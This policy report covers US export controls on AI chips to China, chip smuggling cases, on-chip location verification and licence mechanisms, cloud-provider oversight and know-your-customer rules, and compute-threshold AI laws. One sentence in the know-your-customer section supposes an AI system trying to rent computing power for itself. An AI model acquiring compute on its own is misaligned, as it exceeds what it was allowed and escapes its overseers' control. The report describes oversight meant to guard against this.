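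The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers and keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, in the United States.

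The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must be shipped there before going to China. They then incur a 25% import tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which cites Reuters. The tariff raises revenue without taxing exports.

Licences also limit quantity. According to the regulations, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, applicants must attach a purchase order and state the combined TPP of everything on it. BIS generally licenses no more than the order specifies.

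By 11 May BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Each chip is equivalent to about one H100, so together they would provide half the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. None had shipped by then, and later deliveries stayed low, partly because Beijing restricts H200 imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

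Nvidia itself stopped the shipments in November. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation data-centre chips, which include the H200, to China. She gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. These sales had brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. The January rule remains in force and would not stop Nvidia from applying again.

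Congress may soon restrict that discretion. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one, and the White House could still seek changes.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues, writing three days earlier about drafts then in circulation, describe it as permanent. BIS already presumes that it will deny export licenses for these chips, but it can reverse that policy with a new rule, as it did for the H200. Under the Act, BIS could not allow these sales until the ban ended.

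The Match Act covers chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then impose controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier version would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current one lets them apply for American permission to do so. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government has reason to resist. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, is about tracking chips after export.

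Relying on a dominant vendor also gives that vendor political influence. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led successful lobbying to remove a related measure from the defence bill.

### Evidence of smuggling

The US Justice Department has brought roughly six cases over AI chips smuggled to China, according to GZERO Media. In 2025, investigators in Texas broke up a ring in what they called Operation Gatekeeper. The ring had allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on $160 million worth of chips bound for Hong Kong and China with those of a fictitious company. A Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty that October.

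GZERO Media reports a larger case, in which prosecutors have charged employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, with routing $510 million worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The defendants allegedly set up dummy servers for inspectors to find and used a hairdryer to loosen serial-number labels. The Korea Times describes what appears to be the same case as a conspiracy to smuggle "billions of dollars" of servers. The higher figure may include servers that prosecutors have not traced to China. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

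Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 over exports of B300 chips, a later Blackwell model. They allegedly used a trading company with approved-buyer status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. GZERO Media puts the shipment at 74 servers worth about $40 million. At eight chips per server, that is just under 600 chips.

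Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, allegedly bought servers that ended up with a technology company in Shanghai. Nvidia had accepted Megaspeed into its partner programme in 2023, which gave the company early access to new chips. Megaspeed named the Chinese company Alibaba as an "anchor partner". The American government has opened a criminal investigation, and Singapore is investigating whether false declarations accompanied the purchases. No public charges had followed by early December 2026. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS did not add it to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, along with six other Southeast Asian companies.

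Nvidia says smuggling is insignificant. Citing recent court cases, it told Tom's Hardware that "less than one half of one percent" of controlled products had been diverted. The cases above are roughly consistent with that. The Texas, Super Micro and Taiwanese amounts total $710 million, or about 0.36% of the nearly $200 billion that Nvidia earned from AI chips in 2025. If the Super Micro case involves $2 billion or more, the share rises above 1%.

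But court cases include only the smuggling that investigators found and could prosecute, so the figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate. Tom's Hardware also cites a report that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in three months of 2025. That would be about 2% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, which was $57 billion in the quarter to October 2025 and lower in earlier quarters. This estimate is also rough, partly because black-market prices may inflate it. Physical evidence is sparse. An Israeli security firm, Lava, detected 32 B300s on the network of state-owned China Telecom but could not tell where they were.

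Even Nvidia's half a per cent could give one laboratory a useful amount of computing power. Nvidia's chips made up over 60% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide by the end of 2025, or about 12 million. A leak of half a per cent would be 60,000, enough for three clusters the size of the one Amazon announced in 2023.

Much of the checking on how AI chips are used is done by people with an interest in selling them. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines and to accept inspections, but GZERO Media reports that local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro often carry out these checks. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of helping smugglers. The law also limits exporters' liability for uses they did not know about, which gives them little reason to investigate.

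Having so few vendors makes it possible to close a route quickly. In November 2026 Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The instruction covered most new AI servers for those countries.

### What a limit on quantity can do

Export controls can limit how many advanced chips a country obtains, even if some get through. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". He was lobbying against the controls and had reason to give a high figure. Still, smuggling at the reported rate of $1 billion a quarter would have replaced less than a tenth of that market. Chinese buyers could make up part of the rest by using domestic chips or renting American ones in other countries. BIS began to restrict such rentals only in November 2026.

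The controls still cannot distinguish one use of a chip from another, although the H200 rule is meant to address this by requiring buyers to screen whoever uses the chips. This screening depends on Chinese data-centre operators enforcing American rules against Chinese customers, and BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed buyers in China.

A new control also cannot take back chips that buyers already have. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model on H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after BIS restricted the H800. Buyers who expect a ban can also stockpile, and Chinese antitrust terms from 2020 require Nvidia to let customers in China buy a year's supply of its chips.

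Chips that Chinese companies make and use at home are harder for the United States to control. BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of American controls, and that using them could be a violation too. A multinational with American business has to heed that warning, but a Chinese data centre that buys from Huawei can ignore it. The United States can slow production of these chips by withholding memory and chipmaking machines, though machines already in China will keep working as long as someone can service them.

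## Location tracking and other controls built into chips

Built-in mechanisms can let a vendor or government keep some control over a chip after it is sold. An on-chip mechanism is hardware, firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages a chip) or attached software that reports on a chip or limits what it does. The least demanding proposals would require a chip to report its identity and rough location. Others would require it to prove what work it has done, or prevent it from running without a valid licence.

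### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite navigation works poorly for locating AI chips. The signals often fail to get through data-centre walls, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that an owner could fake the signals. The leading alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

1. The vendor gives each chip a secret key at the factory and keeps the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the chip's signature, but only the chip can produce it.
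2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

The number is new each time, so the owner cannot prepare a reply in advance. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go out and back. The chip's distance d from the server therefore cannot exceed

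d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip. For a reply within 10 milliseconds, that is 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre travels about a third more slowly, so if the signal ran through fibre all the way, the chip is within 1,000 km.

| Time for the reply | Farthest the chip can be | Farthest if all the route is fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
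| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 4,000 km |

A cautious verifier would use the middle column, because signals could travel part of the route by radio, at nearly the speed of light.

The response time gives a maximum distance but no direction. Cables rarely run straight, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign, so the chip seems farther away than it is. A chip in the same city as the server could take 40 milliseconds to answer over a congested link, which would show only that it is within 6,000 km. Adding servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance measured from each one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports tracking, describes a system with a dozen or more servers.

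Enforcing export controls requires only a chip's approximate location. The large Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. Showing that a chip in Hanoi is outside China is harder because the border is only about 140 km away, so the chip would have to respond to a server in Hanoi in under a millisecond.

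A smuggler cannot defeat the timing check by relaying messages. If a computer in Malaysia answers for a chip in Shanghai, it has to forward the random number to Shanghai and wait for the signature, which takes at least 25 milliseconds. The smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and load it into a device in Malaysia, so the method is only as secure as the chip's key storage.

Location verification is also cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports another estimate from the institute, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The estimates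 conflict unless the cheaper version uses existing servers, as a demonstration on H100s did with Google's cloud. Even the higher estimate is small, since each server would cost about as much per year as one H100.

The main weakness is that location checks work only when a chip is switched on and connected. Timing reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, and Transformer reports that smugglers typically divert them in transit. Regulators would therefore be looking for chips that never check in, which would require a register of exported chips and a check-in deadline for each. An unexplained missed deadline could lead to an inspection, in person or by video, though a dishonest owner could stage the video or generate it with AI.

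Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which systems sold together by the vendor keep checking that their neighbours are still present. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid notice, but the checks do not show where the group is.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, mainly to help operators find overheating, faulty or idle chips. It announced the software in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install a small open-source program, called an agent, on their servers. The agent reads data from the chips and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs (Nvidia, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia developed a way to estimate chips' locations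 from such data and from network delays.

The tool also checks cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and configuration, but only for Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can run the agent without that proof.

Nvidia has used its position as a vendor to spread Fleet Intelligence. By early November 2026 it reportedly required Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November it announced that some neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the tool so they could show the Commerce Department's auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia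 expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It gave no starting date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties.

Fleet Intelligence then covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia had delivered the equivalent of about 12 million H100s by the end of 2025. Even if each monitored GPU was equivalent to several H100s, the tool covered at most a few per cent of Nvidia's chips.

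The customer controls the server that runs the agent, so an administrator can remove the agent or block its connection, and the chips will keep working. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable the chips. A control inside the chip, by contrast, would run in firmware that the owner could not replace, because the chip would accept only firmware signed by the vendor.

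Fleet Intelligence is mostly useful to an honest neocloud that wants to prove it still has its chips. A company that buys smuggled chips won't install it. Regulators could still catch the original buyer, because its records would list more chips than the tool did.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of check on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsor the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. By 4 December, congressional leaders had cleared it for the final version with minimal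 changes, Eastland reports, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

The details below come from a version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June, and the final text may differ. It gives the Commerce Department 210 days to recommend mechanisms to Congress and a year to require them. The requirement would apply to AI data-centre chips when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Companies could satisfy it in several ways:

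- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them, or from another organisation that the department considers reliable;
- timing checks against a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

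Only the timing check necessarily involves the chip. An American hyperscaler could probably comply for its foreign data centres by certifying its own inventory, and the law would then rely on the operator to track the chips.

The text says that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It exempts chips in the United States. After two years, the department would have to study stronger mechanisms, including the cost of defeating them at scale, and could then require them.

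The department could waive the rules only if it found that they unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its other powers have not dealt with a large supply of untracked foreign chips. The tracking requirement therefore depends partly on chip supply staying concentrated, since plentiful untracked chips from abroad would give the department a reason to waive it.

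The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were new, unproven and possibly unworkable, according to the news site Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review. Foster told the magazine that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that they could comply, but had never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this.

It is now hard to argue that location tracking is unworkable. Researchers have demonstrated timing checks on H100s, and Nvidia is making neoclouds use software that locates chips. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own TPUs in a similar way. None of these examples tests the method against an owner who is trying to cheat, so it is fairer to call it unproven.

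Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compare the options in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They found timing checks to be the cheapest, according to Infobae. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an introduction to the study for CSET, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If each was roughly equal to an H100, that would be almost 4% of all the computing power Nvidia had delivered by the end of 2025, compared with the 0.5% that Nvidia acknowledges.

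Better tracking would reduce that number, but chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would all pass a location check.

### Proving what a chip has computed

A stronger mechanism would let the owner prove how it used a chip. Some AI chips can already sign a short digital fingerprint of their firmware and settings, a process called remote attestation. A verifier who knows the expected fingerprint can tell whether anyone has changed the firmware or settings. In principle the chip could do the same for the program it runs, but the fingerprint would show only whether the program matched one the verifier had already examined, not what an unfamiliar program did.

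The number of chips working together is easier to check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a mechanism could verify how a cluster is connected and, if regulators had the authority, limit how many chips can join it. Such a limit would mainly affect training, which may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for a leading model (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026). The limit would become less effective if developers learned to train such models across many small clusters.

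Barnett's main concern is whether governments could enforce an international limit on training. Monitoring would ideally distinguish training from ordinary use without revealing too much else, and it would have to let permitted training continue. Countries would also have to trust the monitoring. If they thought a rival could subvert it, they might demand to see everything running on each other's chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the economic benefit of their existing models.

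### Chips that need a licence to run

The most demanding mechanism would stop a chip from running without permission. Aarne, Fist and Withers, writing for the think tank CNAS (2024), propose a hardened security module for all high-performance data-centre AI chips. The module would block any chip that lacked valid, up-to-date firmware and software or, where the rules required one, a current operating licence.

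The licence could be a short message that names the chip and permits a certain number of operations. The issuer would sign the message, and the chip would check the signature with a public key stored inside it. Once the chip had used up its allowance, it would stop until a new licence arrived. A smuggler could not forge a licence without the issuer's secret key, and a licence issued for another chip would not work.

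If a chip only reports its location, a smuggler can hide it by disconnecting it, and it will work as well as before. A chip that needs regular license renewals would eventually become useless if it stayed offline.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would, according to Infobae, require licences to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before connecting. In May 2025 he said he wanted chips not to start without the proper export licence, which Tom's Hardware judged much harder technically than finding a chip's location. His bill would need authority that the Chip Security Act does not provide, because the Act's June text does not direct anyone to require a kill switch.

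A determined buyer could take the chip apart in its own laboratory. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) follows an earlier proposal for a switch in firmware, which would be the fastest to deploy because it could use security hardware that chips already have. That version could be vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point, so the paper proposes building the switch directly into the chip. The switch's usefulness depends largely on whether an attacker who breaks one chip can easily break the rest. If each chip needs days of work with specialised equipment, smuggling thousands of them is hardly worthwhile.

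### Vendors, keys and installed chips

All of these mechanisms depend on the chip's designer, who decides which keys the chip contains and which firmware it accepts. A mechanism built for Nvidia's chips doesn't work on AMD's or Google's, so those companies would have to build their own, and Huawei has no reason to build one for the American government. For now, Nvidia's cooperation alone would cover most of the AI chip supply.

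Chips already installed are a harder problem. James Petrie, a compute-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the key needed for location checks. IAPS estimates that the checks could be introduced in as little as six months. But the owner would have to install the new firmware, and an owner of smuggled chips would refuse. The June text also ties its requirement to exports and transfers, so a chip that stays in a foreign data centre would seem to escape it, although the Commerce Department could still verify the chip's location.

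Stronger controls may need new hardware, and major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. If the world's stock of AI computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, then once every new chip had the mechanism, chips without it would make up about 30% of the total after one year (1/3.3) and 9% after two (1/3.3²). At that rate, each year of delay would add more than twice as much computing power without the mechanism as all previous years combined.

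The older chips would become a smaller share of the total, but those delivered by the end of 2025 would still be enough for about 1,000 clusters the size of Amazon's from 2023. Barnett argues that even if most chips are easy to track, enough untracked ones for a large training run could defeat a limit on training. He considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold.

A location check needs only a reliable list of public keys, but whoever holds the key for issuing operating licences could stop chips all over the world. If Nvidia held that key, governments would have to trust Nvidia, and if the American government held it, every foreign data centre with these chips would depend on Washington. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions the possibility of requiring several parties to approve a chip's use. No party could then authorise a chip alone, but each would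 have a veto if approval had to be unanimous.

### Security and privacy objections

Critics often compare these proposals to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a back door that the American government promoted in the 1990s. Only one commercial phone included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, and officials lost interest because of the dangers of deliberately weakening security. The center opposes the Chip Security Act because it could introduce new vulnerabilities into American chips. Nvidia has campaigned against tracking requirements under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

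The bill's supporters say they do not want those things either, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points to the bill's provision on kill switches and geofences. The comparison with the Clipper chip is also weak for timing checks, because a chip that signs a random number reveals nothing about the data it is processing. It is stronger for operating licences, because an attacker who stole the issuer's key could authorise smuggled chips, and one who blocked renewals could shut down a data centre.

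The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law also argues that location methods can be brittle and that owners can easily fake the location a device reports. The timing method addresses the second problem by measuring the delay instead of relying on the reported location.

A timing check reveals only a chip's rough area. The June text raises greater privacy concerns because it would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and require companies in the supply chain to supply the information. Foreign customers may reasonably worry more about that record than about the timing check. The text directs the department to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops stronger mechanisms, but leaves the details to later rules.

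Foreign buyers may also avoid American chips. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's processors in 2025. Transformer reports the argument that mandatory tracking could push other countries towards suppliers such as Huawei, whose chips it described as far behind in quality and scale. Tracking could also make American chips easier to get, because the June text asks the department to consider more flexible export rules for chips with these mechanisms. A neocloud in a country to which chip exports now need a licence might accept tracking for that reason.

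## Regulating cloud providers and AI laboratories

Controls built into chips would give vendors some ongoing contact with users. Cloud providers already have such contact because they meter each customer's use and can end it at any time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case for using that contact to regulate AI.

By 2024 several governments had begun to write rules for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, but regulators had few ways to detect violations and relied mostly on developers' own reports. A compute provider, here meaning any company that makes large amounts of computing power available, could check those reports. Airlines already do similar work for governments when they verify passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board, as do banks when they look for money laundering.

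Regulating AI developers through cloud providers also saves effort. One provider typically serves several developers, and a regulator can use order sizes to identify the few customers who could be training a frontier model and ignore the rest.

### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues want providers to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules against those who break them.

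Security matters because a trained model is a set of files that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Providers already guard their buildings, update firmware and run firewalls, while customers look after their own passwords, staff and software. Heim and colleagues think these measures are probably enough to stop opportunistic attackers if both sides carry them out, but almost certainly too weak to stop state-backed hackers. They suggest stricter security standards for any provider whose data centres could train a frontier model.

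Record keeping mostly means retaining data that providers already collect, such as who rented which chips and when. After an accident, investigators could use the records to find out who trained or ran the model that caused it. Providers would normally disclose the details only in response to a warrant or a legal reporting requirement.

Verifying that developers comply takes more work. If a law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size, the cloud provider could ask for proof of notification before giving them access to the chips. If a developer says it is training several small models instead, the provider can check that claim against the chips' activity and report a mismatch.

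A cloud provider can enforce rules by refusing a customer, reducing the customer's share of the chips or cutting off its access. Providers routinely suspend accounts, so these measures need no new technology. Blocking a particular model is much harder, because a provider usually can't tell which model a customer is running.

The larger obstacle to enforcement is a lack of clear legal authority. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority for the US government to order a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be dangerous. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners, but only during a declared national emergency. For domestic developers, the government relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets it demand information from companies but does not set up continuing checks. Heim and colleagues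 conclude that a full scheme would probably need new legislation.

### What a provider can observe

Cloud providers can learn a lot about a computing job without opening the customer's files. Heim and colleagues used privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers to work out which data providers hold.

| What the provider can record | What it reveals | How a customer might disguise it |
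|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and the network between them | Whether the customer could train a large model | Very difficult with a single provider |
| Hours of use | The most computing the customer can have done | Very difficult with a single provider |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are working on one job, and roughly what kind | Change the pattern of the work, which wastes computing power |
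| Activity inside each chip | How much computing the customer actually did | Change the pattern of the work, with a similar waste |
| Names, payment details and internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | False documents or borrowed identities |

Cloud providers need to know which hardware a customer used, and for how many hours, to prepare a bill. They also generally monitor power and network traffic to keep their machines working. Only some collect data on activity inside each chip.

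A bill is enough for a first estimate of how much computing a customer has done. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting, and the basic calculation is

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation,

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. At a utilisation of 34%, a customer would need about 38,000 H100s for 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. (Heim and colleagues give a figure of around 60,000 H100s for the same case, but by this formula that many would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶.)

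Assuming 100% utilisation gives the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed. For 5,000 H100s rented for 90 days, that is about 3.8 × 10²⁵, or twice that with 8-bit numbers, so the bill proves that the customer did not reach 10²⁶ on those chips. A larger bill does not prove that a customer used 10²⁶ operations to train a single model, because a customer that rented 50,000 H100s may have trained one very large model, trained dozens of small ones, or run a chatbot.

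Telling the training of a model apart from its use requires what Heim and colleagues call workload classification. In 2024 they expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with the chips exchanging data among themselves in regular patterns and exchanging little with outside networks. Chips that serve a chatbot, by contrast, receive messages and send replies all day.

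Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. One group used a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT, and its software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job involved. Heim and colleagues doubt that this result would carry over to commercial data centres, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

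Even 95% accuracy could be too low. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are training runs that the law requires it to report. Software that was wrong 5% of the time would correctly flag nine or ten of them, but it would also flag about 50 jobs that did not need reporting. More than four in five reports to the regulator would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what their jobs are, using the software to check the declarations, and investigating doubtful cases before reporting anyone.

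A cloud provider cannot normally see a customer's code, training data or finished model, and many providers design their services to prevent such access. The provider therefore cannot confirm that a developer ran a required safety test or left data on dangerous viruses out of its training set. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually help. It processes data in a sealed area of the chip that the provider cannot read, and the customer could use the same hardware to prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest. The methods resemble the remote attestation already available on some AI chips, but when Heim and colleagues wrote, developers had not fully tested them for this purpose in commercial use.

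### Know-your-customer rules for compute

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks like those in banking, because a record of 50,000 chips is of limited use if the name on the account is false. At the time, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still legally rent one, and American cloud companies had no duty to verify its identity.

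The scheme would apply only to customers using about as much compute as it took to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The government would revise this threshold as training methods improved. The cloud provider would keep a running total for each customer and begin its checks before the customer reached the threshold. It would ask for proof of incorporation, the names of directors, a description of the project and the identities of the people who ultimately own or control the company (its beneficial owners). It would then check the answers against government registers.

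The provider would look more closely at some customers, for instance if the source of their money was unclear or they wanted far more compute than leading models normally take. It would report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim also want the provider to confirm that the customer is a real legal entity, in case an AI system tries to rent computing power for itself.

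Regulators of cloud providers could face problems that bank regulators have already met. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty and reporting rose sharply. Many customers then split up their cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could likewise divide its work among several cloud providers. Providers could catch this by comparing their records, but antitrust law may restrict how much competitors can share.

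Compliance is also expensive. By one estimate, American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a much smaller burden for compute because only a few customers and providers would cross the threshold. This is plausible for a scheme with a high threshold, but the US government proposed a broader one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. A law-firm summary, Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Proposes Rule On IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, sets out the main duties:

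- Each provider would keep a written identification programme and make sure that its foreign resellers had one too.
- It would collect and verify the names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses of foreign customers and their beneficial owners.
- It would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.
- It would report foreign customers' training of large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity.

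The Commerce Department could also forbid or restrict dealings with particular foreign customers or whole jurisdictions.

The rule covered foreign customers who rented even a single server, whom Egan and Heim's scheme would have left out, but it did not cover American developers. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that attackers could exploit this gap by recruiting Americans to open accounts for them or by pretending to be American. Another think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, questioned whether identity checks would stop sophisticated hackers. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used valid accounts to stay hidden, and argued that the rule could take resources away from real cyber defence.

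These objections mainly concern hacking, the problem that the original order addressed. Hackers need only a few ordinary servers, so they can hide among millions of customers. A company that wants 38,000 H100s for three months cannot hide that way, though it can lie about who owns it.

In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition asked that cloud providers preparing the AI reports be allowed to rely on what customers certified about their own models. That would spare providers some work, but it would bring back the self-reporting that Heim and colleagues wanted providers to check.

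The Commerce Department seems never to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The blog Chemical Facility Security News, which had followed the rule through its White House reviews, had reported no further steps by May 2026, though this is weak evidence on its own because the blogger could have missed one. By then, President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the AI reports, but the identity checks still had a legal basis in an order he had signed in January 2021.

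American policy has since returned to know-your-customer (KYC) requirements through chip export rules. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must now obtain records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers.

### Laws that bind the developer

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule affects a developer only through the company that rents it chips. Other laws regulate developers directly, whether they rent Nvidia's chips or design their own. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use the amount of compute spent on training a model to determine which developers they cover.

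| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Size of company | No minimum | Heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework |
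| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025, with fines a year later | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 also falls on the developer, whatever chips it uses.

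In the EU Act, the 10²⁵ threshold creates a legal presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk. The Act covers any model that a company puts on the European market, even if the company and all its chips are elsewhere. The Commission can demand access to a model to test it, and can order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

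California's law mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must then follow that framework, but the law does not set a level of risk at which it must stop. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which matters when outsiders cannot easily inspect a developer.

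At a utilisation of 34%, about 3,800 H100s could reach the European threshold in 90 days, while the American thresholds would require about 38,000. Many more companies can obtain the smaller number, so the European law probably covers more developers, though it applies only to those that offer their models in Europe.

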